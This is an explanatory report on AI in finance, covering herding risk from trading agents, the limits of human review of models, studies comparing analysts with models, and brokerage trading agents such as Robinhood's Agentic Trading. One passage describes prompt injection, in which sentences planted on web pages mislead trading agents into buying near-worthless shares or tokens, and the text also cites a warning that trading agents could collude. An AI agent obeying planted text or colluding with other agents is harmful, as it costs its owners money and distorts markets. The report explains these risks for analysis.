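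Recent trading in British government bonds (gilts) shows why the speed of selling matters. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes how hedge funds sold gilts after war broke out in the Middle East. Their net borrowing against gilts fell by about 40% from £100 billion. The sales amplified some price moves, but they took about a month, some hedge funds bought while others sold, and the market kept working.

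In autumn 2022, insurers and pension funds sold about half as many gilts by value as hedge funds did in 2026, or 80% as many when measured by exposure to interest rates. But they sold them within a single week, more than three times as fast as the hedge funds by the interest-rate measure, and the market became so disorderly that the Bank of England had to step in. AI agents that reached the same decision on the same morning could sell even faster.

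### The Bank of England's November 2026 report

The Bank returned to AI agents in its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026. It noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both singly and in interacting groups. It also warned that financial firms are becoming more connected because they depend on the same technologies and suppliers.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was concerned agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted.

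Suppose, for example, that a bank has a million customers with $10,000 each on deposit. If 1% leave on a given day for a better interest rate, the bank has to find $100 million. If 20% use agents that all spot the better rate and move their money on the same morning, it has to find $2 billion. Each customer gains a little from the move, but the bank may have to sell bonds at a bad price to pay them.

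The committee thinks agents have had only limited use in the most important financial functions so far. In July, the Bank reported that trading firms used more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding support and surveillance. It thought this could change if AI began to beat traditional models in tests. In November, Jonathan Hall, a committee member, warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

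These are warnings about what could happen rather than findings about what agents have done. To get better evidence, the Bank is working with the BIS on Project Logos, which puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Researchers can change the agents' design and see what makes them herd. How well the results apply to real markets will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms use.

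Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person in the loop for every action an agent takes. In the speech, Breeden suggests looking at market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, and at whether agents' goals could include public policy aims.

### Costs that don't appear in the return

Suppose a model compares two plans for a nursing home. The first earns the owner $2 million a year. The second cuts the night staff and earns $2.4 million, but causes harm to patients that would cost $1 million a year if the owner had to pay for it. A model that maximises the owner's return selects the second plan, although it leaves everyone together $600,000 a year worse off. Better forecasts of the owner's return would not correct this, because that return excludes the harm to patients.

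Private equity investors have faced choices of this kind. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied US nursing homes using the records of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Homes owned by private equity tended to admit healthier patients, so simply comparing death rates would have been misleading. The study relied instead on patients often choosing a home close to where they live, because whether that home has a private equity owner has little to do with how ill the patient is.

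Among short-stay patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance, going to one owned by private equity raised the risk of death by about 11%. These homes also had fewer nurses per patient and complied less well with care standards. An earlier version of the study estimated a 10% increase, or about 20,150 extra deaths over twelve years. A model trained on simple death rates could have missed the harm because the private equity homes had healthier patients.

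The harm isn't inevitable. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* that private equity owners tended to increase staffing where nursing homes competed strongly for patients and to reduce it where they didn't. This suggests the owners responded to whatever affected their profits.

People chose these nursing homes, negotiated the purchases and approved the budgets. Requiring a human decision-maker therefore doesn't protect patients if that person is paid to reach the same goal the model was given.

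Tenants can face a similar problem. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords to help them keep rents high. RealPage agreed in 2025 to a settlement that restricts its use of such data. Landlords could reject the recommendations but had little reason to reject one that raised the rent. Unlike the simulated speculators, the software allegedly combined competitors' information, which gave prosecutors a specific practice to challenge.

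### AI in shareholder voting

Investors also affect outsiders through their votes. Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on matters such as executive pay, mergers and reports on pollution or working conditions. Large fund managers vote at thousands of meetings a year on behalf of savers, and many have relied on advice from two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis.

In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using proxy advisers for its US shareholder votes. It planned to use an internal AI system, Proxy IQ, to analyse information from more than 3,000 company meetings a year.

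AI suits part of the work of shareholder voting. Companies publish their proposals weeks ahead, the documents follow a fairly standard form, and a model can compare a pay plan with hundreds of others. The early notice also gives a person time to approve the important votes, unlike in fast trading. However, the investment manager can't reverse a vote after the meeting, and the share price will seldom show whether the vote was right.

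If many managers replaced the two advisers with the same few language models, advice could remain just as concentrated. Companies might also learn to word their proposals so that the models recommend voting for them. A manager could test for this by giving its system the same proposal in several wordings and checking whether the vote changes. It could then send close or sensitive votes to a person, who would see the arguments on each side before seeing the system's recommendation.

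### Constraints, consultation and vetoes

A written constraint bars an investor or a model from certain actions, however profitable. For a nursing home, it could require a minimum number of nursing hours per patient per day. Software can check every proposed purchase against such a rule, and the rule applies even when managers are under pressure to raise profits. But such a rule covers only harms that someone foresaw and can measure. An owner could meet the staffing minimum and cut spending on food or repairs instead.

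A firm can also easily drop a constraint of its own when it becomes expensive, which is a reason to put the most important constraints into law, though that can be difficult. In 2024, the US government adopted a minimum of 3.48 nursing hours per resident per day in nursing homes, but a federal court in Texas struck it down the following year, before it took effect.

Consulting the people an investment affects can reveal harms that nobody wrote down. Nurses may know that one person can't safely cover two floors at night, and tenants may know which repairs the last owner kept postponing. Consultation takes weeks, which is acceptable when buying a company or an apartment block. But the investor can ignore what people say, and future patients or tenants can't be consulted.

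A human veto works best when the person who holds it doesn't share in the deal's profits, hears directly from the people affected and has to give reasons for approving a plan that those people oppose. Without those conditions, it adds little to what the nursing-home investors already had. A cautious reviewer may also block purchases that would have rescued a failing home.

For private deals, written constraints, consultation and a veto work better together. The constraints set a fixed minimum of protection against known dangers, consultation helps find the others, and the veto stops the investor from ignoring the concerns people raise. In fast markets, there is no time to consult anyone about an order, and a veto inside one firm does little about a crowded trade when its supervisor can't see the other firms' positions. Those markets have to rely mainly on written constraints, through trading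 halts and limits on borrowing, and exchanges and regulators have to set them based on the whole market.

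## What human judgement adds, and what it fails to catch

A person who can approve or veto a machine's decision is useful only if they have information the machine lacks or notice when it has gone wrong. These are separate abilities. An analyst who has met a company's customers may improve a model's forecast and still miss that the program is about to buy 100,000 shares instead of 10,000, an error that a clerk with no opinion about the company might spot at once. Researchers have tested people's forecasts much more often than their ability to catch a machine's mistakes, so the case for human involvement is stronger in investment research than in supervision.

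### Stock analysts against a model

Stock analysts at brokerages publish target prices, which are forecasts of what a share will cost in 12 months. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a model to make the same forecasts and compared its forecasts with the analysts' for the same shares and dates. A 2022 draft by Cao and colleagues used 948,054 target prices from 11,341 analysts, covering 6,190 companies.

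The model used company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company filings, news and social media, all from before the analyst's forecast. The researchers excluded the analysts' own forecasts. In the draft, the model combined five machine-learning methods, from simple linear ones to decision trees and a neural network.

Maryland Smith's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024) reports that an AI's forecasts were more accurate than analysts' 54.5% of the time between 2001 and 2018. Correcting the analysts' forecasts for predictable biases, caused by their incentives or psychology, raised their share of wins by only about one percentage point, to 46.5%. Most of the AI's lead therefore seems to have come from something else, probably the amount of information it could process.

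The researchers then gave the analysts' forecasts to the model as an extra input. The combined model beat the AI-only version in 54.8% of forecasts, according to Alpha Architect's summary of the article. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. The 2022 draft defined an extreme error as one larger than 90% of the errors analysts had made on the same company over the previous three years.

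The 40% is the best measure of what the analysts added, because it compares the model with and without their help. The 90% is weaker evidence, because the AI alone would probably have achieved a good part of that improvement. When one analyst makes a wild error about a company, almost any second forecaster will be closer. The win rates show only how often each side was closer, not by how much.

The combination differs from human oversight because no analyst saw, corrected or vetoed the AI's forecast. The program used the analysts' forecasts as data and produced the final forecast. The study is good evidence that people know things a model doesn't capture, but it doesn't show that a person who reviews a model's output will improve it.

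### Why a less accurate forecaster can still help

The analysts improved the AI's forecasts even though they were less accurate on average. This is possible because the two made different mistakes. If neither forecaster is biased, adding the less accurate one helps as long as

correlation between their errors < typical error of the better forecaster ÷ typical error of the worse one

Suppose a model's return forecasts are typically wrong by 20 percentage points and an analyst's by 22. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the best mix is 62% model and 38% analyst, with a typical error of 18.7 points. If the correlation is 0.95, which is higher than the ratio of the two error sizes (20/22, or 0.91), the analyst's forecast should get no weight, even though the analyst is just as accurate as before.

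An analyst is most useful when they work from different information than the model does. If they read the model's forecast first and change it slightly, their errors will be almost the same as the model's, and the firm will gain little from paying for both.

The analysts did better than the AI on companies that were small and illiquid, in financial distress or in fast-changing industries, and on those with many intangible assets, such as research or a strong team. The AI did better when there was a lot of public information to read. This supports Ross Dawson's view that human-first decisions suit situations where data are limited or hard to interpret. But market impact limits how much a fund can earn from the analysts' advantage in small, illiquid companies.

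The advantage can also shift over time. Data companies began selling measures that require machine learning to process, such as satellite counts of cars in shop car parks. Analysts who covered the affected companies then caught up with the researchers' AI, but mainly if their employers had hired AI specialists.

### Newer tests

The data in this study end in 2018, before modern language models. A current model can read a struggling company's loan agreements or compare the company's research with its rivals', so analysts may have lost some of their advantage. Researchers can't simply repeat the test with a new language model on the old data, because the model's training data may include what happened to the shares.

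Some newer evidence favours the analysts. In a preliminary draft, Ye finds that human analysts benefit more than algorithms do when the information about companies improves. This is hard to reconcile with the AI's lead on companies with a lot of public information, although better information isn't the same as more information.

In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025) looked for signs of machine learning in the portfolios of US share funds between 2002 and 2022. They trained a neural network to forecast returns from company data, more than 2 million filings, 697 million news articles and 261,179 transcripts of earnings calls. They then measured how far each fund departed from its benchmark index in the direction implied by the network's forecasts. The tenth of funds that followed the forecasts most closely beat the tenth that followed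 them least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk.

Copying such signals mechanically requires a lot of trading, but the funds that followed them most closely traded less than others. Hu and colleagues infer from this that the managers combined machine learning with their own expertise. But they didn't observe any manager using a model, and a manager who found the same shares by reading company accounts would get the same score. Firms with more AI specialists did score higher, which makes the inference more plausible. Still, part of the gap in returns may come from the lowest-scoring funds, whose holdings went against the signals, rather than from anything the top managers did well.

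In a simulation by Ed deHaan of Stanford and colleagues, a model used public information to alter the portfolios of real fund managers and did much better than the managers had. DeHaan told Fortune (2025) that the study was a thought experiment in which no rival had the same tool, and that "the game changes" as soon as everybody starts using it.

### How predictable fund managers are

If a program can predict what a manager will do next, the fund may not need the manager for that decision. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) tested how well a program could predict trades at 1,706 US share funds, with holdings data from 1990 to 2023. For each fund, a neural network learned from 20 quarters of past trades, along with data on the companies, similar funds and the economy. It then predicted whether the manager would buy more of each share, sell some or hold over the next eight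 quarters. Any change of less than 1% counted as holding.

The network predicted managers' actions correctly 71% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the manager's most common action. Managers were easier to predict if they had been in the job for a long time or ran several funds, and harder if they had more of their own money in the fund.

The least predictable fifth of managers beat similar funds by 0.36% over the following four quarters, while the most predictable fifth trailed by 0.42%. Cohen and colleagues also found that, within each fund, the holdings whose trades the network predicted correctly returned 7.07% a year, compared with 7.98% for those it got wrong. So a program could probably copy much of a manager's routine, but a fund that replaced the manager with that program would tend to lose the more valuable decisions.

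At a conference in December 2025, Jonathan Reuter, a finance professor at Boston College, raised several objections in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance* (Reuter, 2025). The simplest is that copying a trade requires predicting its size and date as well as its direction. A manager who adds 2% to a holding and one who triples it both count as buying. The discussion also includes a critique Reuter requested from ChatGPT, which raised doubts about how much of the accuracy came from correctly predicting no change.

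Reuter was also not convinced that unpredictable trades show skill or effort. Shares chosen at random would be very hard to predict, but choosing them would take no skill. Funds sometimes have to trade because their investors add or withdraw money. A fund that drifts from its usual style will also be harder to predict, and may earn more than its peers just because it holds different kinds of shares.

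Cohen and colleagues answer part of this in the February 2026 version of their paper. After adjusting for common investment styles and risks, they still find a gap in returns of 0.78% to 0.82% between the least and most predictable managers. The adjustment doesn't rule out effects of investors' deposits and withdrawals. Reuter also found that some of the estimated effects were tiny and others absurdly large. Taken literally, a typical difference in fund size would change the network's accuracy, which can only be between 0 and 1, by almost 3,000. This is probably a problem with units. It weakens the findings about which funds are predictable, but not the 71% or the gap in returns.

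### Funds run by people and funds run by programs

Comparing whole funds avoids the problem of judging single forecasts, because a fund's return includes everything its people and programs did, after costs. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic hedge funds, which trade by computerised rules with little or no daily human intervention, with discretionary ones, where people make the daily decisions. The study used a database of more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014 and covered both share funds and macro funds, which bet on things like interest rates and currencies.

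| Type of fund | Yearly return after fees and risk adjustment | Volatility | Return ÷ volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic share | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Discretionary share | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic macro funds earned three times as much as discretionary ones but took about twice the risk. The last column adjusts for risk, and systematic funds lead slightly there in both groups, by 0.14 and 0.09. These gaps are too small to mean much, because luck alone typically moves a ratio like this by about 0.23 over 18 and a half years.

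Harvey and his three co-authors had all worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, so they had an interest in showing that such funds are at least as good as those run by people. They classified a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm" or "computer". This will have put some funds in the wrong group, which would make the two types look more alike than they are. They found large differences between funds within each type, so an investor who knew only whether a person or a program made the decisions would know little about how good the fund was.

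Most of those programs followed conventional rules. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied hedge funds that used AI to choose investments and found that their early lead faded. NBER's summary of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), puts that lead at about 0.5% a month before 2017. After that, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

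Better firms might have adopted AI sooner, which would make AI look more effective than it is. But AI funds still outperformed other funds run by the same firm by about 0.35% a month. The evidence comes from few funds, since only 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample used AI in 2023, and they managed about $12 billion in 2024. Many of the other funds used conventional algorithms, so the comparison is between newer and older methods more than between machines and people.

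The paper also provides evidence on whether AI makes investors move together. The average correlation between the returns of two AI funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds with similar strategies. However, an August 2025 version, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), reported that AI funds moved together more than others. Because the finding reversed within a year, it is a weak basis for dismissing the risk of herding.

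Firms where people make the investment decisions may also gain from using AI for research. Ivy College of Business' *Generative AI and Asset Management*, a notice of a Review of Financial Studies article, reports that hedge funds using generative AI beat non-users by about 2% to 4% a year. Slides for the research, also titled *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), give a range of 1.8% to 3.5% and link the gains to funds with AI specialists and to information about individual companies. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so the record is short, and the advantage may fade as the earlier one did.

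Headline returns are much less informative. Hedgeweek reports that Chinese share funds run by computer models returned 44.7% in one year, more than 20 percentage points ahead of funds run by people. The comparison covers only that year and doesn't adjust for the risks the funds took or the kinds of shares they held.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it came from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence of both, most of it from outside finance. Doctors, judges and supply-chain workers often give too little weight to AI advice. But recruiters did worse at screening job applications when they had a very good AI, because they trusted it and stopped paying attention. In another study,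 people relied too heavily on AI predictions, especially when they came with explanations.

An accurate system is particularly hard to supervise because its mistakes are rare. Suppose a reviewer sees 300 proposed trades a day and one in 1,000 contains a serious error, which is about one error every three days. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time, and nothing in an ordinary week will distinguish them from a careful reviewer.

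A careful reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly stops only 2% of the good trades would stop about six good trades a day and one bad trade a week. About 40 of every 41 trades they stopped would have been fine. Traders would complain about the delays, and the reviewer would have good reason to think the next suspicious trade is probably fine too.

Few controlled studies have measured fatigue among people who approve trades, but two accidents at trading firms fit this pattern. Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 e-mails about the fault that ruined the firm, and Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Neither case shows how often reviewers catch errors.

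Even an attentive reviewer cannot tell whether a single forecast is right, since a useful forecasting model in a liquid market may be right only 50.5% of the time. A reviewer can realistically catch a malfunction, such as a wrong unit, a duplicated order or a purchase of shares in a company that has just announced it is bankrupt, but automatic checks can catch many of these more cheaply. That leaves the reviewer to notice unusual facts that the model has no data on and nobody thought to write a check for.

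People who consult an AI can forecast less accurately even when they are free to form their own opinion. In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) describes an experiment, published by Harvard Business Review, in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast share prices. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and made less accurate predictions than those who talked to colleagues. The colleagues' help may partly explain the difference, but the result is still a warning for firms that plan to replace an investment meeting with a chatbot.

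### When people change the machine's decision

A reviewer who catches a mistake still has to make a better decision. Zillow's managers allegedly made the algorithm's offers worse, but they had a growth target, so the case is weak evidence of what an ordinary reviewer would do.

Yang and colleagues ran a fairer test with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers a new investment in personal loans. They built a machine-learning model that advised on these loans and showed its advice to the bank's advisers, who had the final say. The advisers changed the type of advice significantly, but they neither lowered nor raised its average quality compared with the AI alone.

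People and models may have different faults. King's College London describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. The advisers tended to project their own preferences onto the clients, especially when they recommended riskier portfolios. Most of the language models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, giving up returns for little reduction in long-term volatility. If a risk-seeking adviser reviews a cautious model's recommendation, the two faults might cancel out, but the client's portfolio would then depend on which adviser reviewed it.

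A firm can test whether its own reviewers help by planting faulty proposals among the real ones and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It can block any planted proposals they approve from reaching the market. With 50 planted proposals, a catch rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The firm could then use this measured rate, instead of a guess, in the rule for when human approval is worthwhile.

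Judging overrides takes longer. The firm has to record what the machine would have done each time someone overruled it, then compare the results. Suppose good overrides gain 0.5% on average, but unrelated factors give their results a standard deviation of about 5%. The firm would need about 400 overrides to reach a t-statistic of 2, which takes about four years at two a week. Until then, people will probably remember the overrides that saved the firm money better than those that lost it money.

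### Advice that people are willing to follow

Another stage of the savings bank experiment showed a clearer benefit. The researchers gave customers money to invest in the loans and let them make a first choice. Each customer then received advice from one of three sources, assigned at random: the AI alone, the AI and an adviser together, or the AI and an adviser together but with the advice labelled as human. The customers could then change their investments.

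Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew an adviser had worked on it, especially for riskier loans, and they earned more as a result. Knowing that an AI had been involved made little difference, which suggests that they were not responding to a belief that a person and a machine give better advice together. In a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from emotional trust.

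The adviser therefore made the advice more persuasive but not measurably better. The customers gained because the advice was already good. If the model had a fault that the advisers missed, the same trust would lead more customers to follow bad advice. A bank that puts a person's name on automated advice should check that advice more carefully, because its customers will probably question it less.

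Human contact can also keep people from abandoning an algorithm at a bad time. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied a Vanguard service in which an algorithm manages each client's portfolio and a human adviser explains it. Vanguard assigned clients to advisers according to workload, so the pairings were close to random. The researchers could therefore compare clients whose advisers tended to keep their other clients with clients whose advisers tended to lose them.

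One study found that in ordinary markets, clients of advisers who were good at retaining clients were about 23% less likely to leave. These advisers made a bigger difference in turbulent markets. They did not choose the investments, so any benefit came from how clients behaved. Someone who leaves during a crash and sells everything may miss the recovery. But the study measured whether clients stayed, not whether they became richer, and one of its authors worked at Vanguard, which earns fees from clients who stay.

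### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

The order in which people and machines give their opinions may also matter. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft Research and several European institutions, compared two AI assistants on a simulated trading platform. The 21 participants chose from 31 funds to build a diversified portfolio for a fictional, rather cautious 40-year-old who wanted to invest for about ten years.

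Each participant used two AI assistants. One recommended funds directly. The other prompted participants to write down what they planned to buy or sell and why, then inserted comments into their text. For example, if a participant wrote that they wanted more technology shares, the assistant might comment that the portfolio already held a lot of them.

According to a companion paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), participants built slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades with the assistant that commented on their plans. They also seemed to feel more responsible for their decisions. When they used the assistant that made recommendations, they tended to blame it for results they didn't like. But that assistant offered more new ideas and took less effort to use, and participants were evenly split over which one they preferred.

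Asking for the person's view first also has a drawback. Some participants had already settled on a plan by the time the AI commented, and found it hard to accept suggestions that didn't fit the plan. A reviewer who has defended a purchase in writing may be slower to abandon it.

With only 21 participants, the study is too small to rule out luck as the cause of a slight improvement, and better diversification isn't the same as higher returns. The two assistants also differed in more than timing, since one gave recommendations and the other gave feedback. The study therefore can't show whether participants did better because they had thought first or because feedback is more useful than recommendations. But there is a separate statistical reason to ask for the person's view first, which is to keep the person's errors from becoming copies of the model's.

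### Which kinds of involvement have measured benefits

Among the ways humans can improve investment decisions, making independent forecasts has the strongest evidence. These forecasts made a good model more accurate and prevented many of its worst errors, at least up to 2018. Human advisers make clients measurably more likely to follow automated advice and stay with it, which helps clients when the advice is good. Having people write down their own view before they consult an AI is promising, but there is little evidence for it.

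Human approval of individual decisions has much less support, although this is what firms and regulators most often mean by a human in the loop. In the savings bank test, giving people the final say did not make the advice measurably better. Approval may still be worthwhile for a large purchase that the investor can't reverse, but the firm would be relying on reasoning about possible losses, because nobody has shown that its reviewers catch enough bad deals.

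A fund that invests in small companies could put this into practice by asking its analysts to record their forecasts before they see the model's. A fixed formula, tested on past cases, would then combine the two. An analyst could still stop a purchase, but would have to name a fact the model didn't have, such as a customer who is about to leave. The fund would log each veto and later check whether the fact turned out to be true. It could often do this within months, long before it could tell from returns whether the vetoes had made money.

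## Language-model agents that place trades

A trading agent is a language-model system with permission to send orders to a broker, an exchange or a blockchain. Given one written instruction, it can read about companies, make forecasts and send the orders itself. A fund that combines its analysts' forecasts with a model's still needs people to read about each company and separate software to send the orders.

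### From an instruction to an order

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer puts it inside an ordinary program and gives it a list of tools, such as one that looks up a price and one that places an order. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The program repeats these steps until the model produces a final answer.

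Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy $2,000 of the manufacturer's shares if this morning's results beat analysts' forecasts. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page from a US broker popular with individual investors, lists ten tools that an agent could use for an order like this. The agent first searches for the company's name to find its ticker, the short code that identifies a share. It then looks up the results and forecasts on the web and finds that the company earned $1.10 a share when analysts expected $1.00.

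Next, the agent fetches the share price, which is $50.20, and checks that the account has enough cash. It drafts an order for 39 shares at no more than $50.30 each. Another tool simulates the order and returns any warnings. If the customer has asked to approve trades, the agent waits for approval. Otherwise it places the order, and the broker records it.

Small error rates add up over a chain of steps. If an agent gets each of six steps right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about six orders in 100 will contain a mistake.

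### Where the order can go wrong

The user's instruction may be ambiguous. In one example from Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the user tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock every time its price drops by at least 2% in one day. If the stock is down 3% all day and the agent checks it seven times, the agent might spend either $100 or $700 and still be following the instruction as worded.

The information an agent uses can be old or false. In September 2008, a six-year-old article about United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced online, and the airline's shares fell by about three quarters within minutes. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly lost about 1% of their value. Comparing several websites won't help an agent if they all copied the same false report. An agent can also misinterpret a correct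 number. The manufacturer's $1.10 may include a one-time gain from selling a building, which the analysts left out of their $1.00.

An agent may also buy stock in the wrong company. People make this mistake too. In 2020, the SEC suspended trading in Zoom Technologies (ticker ZOOM), partly because investors were confusing it with the video-call company Zoom (ticker ZM). A customer who doesn't know the right ticker won't catch the error when approving the order.

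An agent that confuses dollars with shares might order 2,000 shares for about $100,000 when it meant to spend $2,000. A broker would reject this order if the account held only $2,000, but might accept it if the account held $150,000. Models can also misread data in less obvious ways. Nof1, a company that runs trading contests between language models, found in early trials that several models read a list of prices in the wrong order, despite a note that the newest came first.

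An agent receives both its owner's instructions and the web pages it reads as text, so it can mistake a sentence on a page for an instruction. Attackers can plant such sentences deliberately, which security researchers call prompt injection. Someone who owns a nearly worthless share or token could profit by misleading agents into buying it. Manipulators have more reason to try this in thin markets, where the same spending raises the price more. If 1,000 agents each spent $1,700, the estimated price rise under the square-root rule would be about 0.3% for the liquid share in the earlier examples and roughly 6% for the small crypto token, although the token order is outside the range where the rule is reliable.

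Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent given the same news twice may buy the first time and do nothing the second. If it buys in seven out of ten test runs, its true rate of buying could be from about 35% to 93%. An owner could run the agent several times and trade only when most runs agree. This would reduce the random variation, but not the mistakes that every run makes.

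When something goes wrong, the broker's record shows the order but may not show what the agent had read. Zhu and Cai point out that even a profitable system may be unacceptable if nobody can reconstruct which sources it used, which version of the model was running and who authorised the trade. An owner therefore needs to save the web pages as the agent saw them, because the pages may change later.

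### Research, permission and skill

FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, a guide to one agent program, separates research from permission to trade. By default, the program does everything except send the orders. The guide also warns that nothing in the software predicts what markets will do.

A firm can test an agent's research by checking its factual claims against the original documents. It can test the limits on the agent's trading permissions by telling the agent to make a forbidden trade and confirming that the broker blocks it. Neither test shows that the agent's trades will make money. To assess that, the firm needs a record of trades the agent chose before anyone knew the outcome.

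An agent that doesn't improve a firm's trades may still be worth having, for example if it saves an analyst ten hours a week. Zhu and Cai keep such savings separate from investment returns, so that a well-written report doesn't count as a profitable trade.

### Robinhood's Agentic Trading

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May 2026. Customers can connect products such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI systems use other software. At first, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they had bought. Robinhood later added options and crypto.

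The customer opens a separate account for the agent and chooses how much money to put in it. The agent can trade only in that account, but it can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past transactions. The separate account therefore limits the agent's losses without limiting the data it could reveal. Once the data reach the company that runs the agent, that company's terms apply instead of Robinhood's.

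According to Robinhood's launch announcement (2026), customers get an alert whenever the agent trades, can follow its activity live and can disconnect it with one tap. These controls put the customer on the loop, but the alert arrives only after the trade. The agent may also show the customer an order before placing it, although it can skip this if the customer has told it to trade without asking.

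In September, Robinhood added agents to its own app. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* said that these agents require approval of each trade by default, and that continuous and scheduled trading were coming soon. The default matters because many people never change a setting. But the customer who approves the trade often also wrote the instruction, and may read the order expecting it to be right, as Citigroup's trader did.

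If the agent only buys shares with the $2,000 in its account, it can lose at most $2,000. That limit is less certain for options, which give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the agent's account should exclude those strategies if the deposit is meant to be the limit.

Customers have taken up the service quickly, though it started with none. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July 2026, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. By the end of that month, nearly 100,000 accounts together held over $100 million. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened an agent account. On Robinhood's earnings call on 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said the accounts held over $250 million, according to a transcript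 in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

That is roughly $1,700 per customer and about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep at Robinhood. Most agent users seem to be experimenting with small sums. The figures don't show how many let an agent trade without approval, or whether the agents made money.

Other companies offer similar services. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists agent products from the broker Public (March), the crypto exchange Coinbase (June) and the financial company SoFi (June). Alpaca, a broker for people who trade through software, was already letting language models connect in 2025. It also offers accounts with simulated money, where an owner can find many of the mistakes described above for free.

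### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the SEC chairman about these services. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July.

Some of the questions are about what the SEC did before the launch, such as whether it consulted the brokers and AI companies or formally approved any of them. Others are about which protections it requires. The protections suggested in the letter are approval procedures, transaction logs, a process for customer disputes, restrictions on the data a model can access, and limits on funding, positions and order sizes. Robinhood's service already has versions of several of these, but Robinhood chose them and could change them.

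The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC had studied the risk that agents would act on invented, outdated or manipulated information, and whether similar agents might trade alike and make markets more volatile. Robinhood's agents still manage too little money to move the whole market. If they put all $250 million into one large company's shares on the same morning, they would affect that company's share price but hardly any others. The concern about agents trading alike is better founded for small companies and tokens.

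The hardest questions are about responsibility. Robinhood states in its terms that it does not control, supervise or audit customers' agents, and that customers bear the losses. The lawmakers asked in their letter whether a broker can reduce its legal duties through such terms, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law or report any customer losses.

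### Tests with real or recorded trades

Because language models may have memorized past prices, the best evidence of their trading skill comes from trades recorded before the outcome was known. Recording trades in advance with pretend money is enough to rule out hindsight, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have got the same prices with real orders.

Zhu and Cai cite a test of this kind by Carlin and colleagues (2026), in which AI managed household portfolios. The portfolios were concentrated in few investments, and their excess returns were not statistically significant. The AI may still have had skill. An AI that truly added 5% a year to a portfolio whose excess return had a volatility of 15% would typically need 36 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. But a household bears the extra risk of a concentrated portfolio from the first day. If each share has a volatility of 30% that is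 unrelated to the others, the resulting volatility is about 9.5% for a portfolio of ten shares and 4.2% for one of 50.

The best-known contest with real money is Nof1's Alpha Arena. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade crypto futures for 17 days. They got the same instructions and market data but no news, and they traded without human approval. They could borrow, so their positions were often much larger than their account balances.

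| Model | Return after 17 days |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Max | about +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | about +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about −31% |
| Grok 4 | about −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about −57% |
| GPT-5 | about −63% |

These results include trading fees. Bitcoin ended the contest close to where it started, so holding it would have beaten four of the six models.

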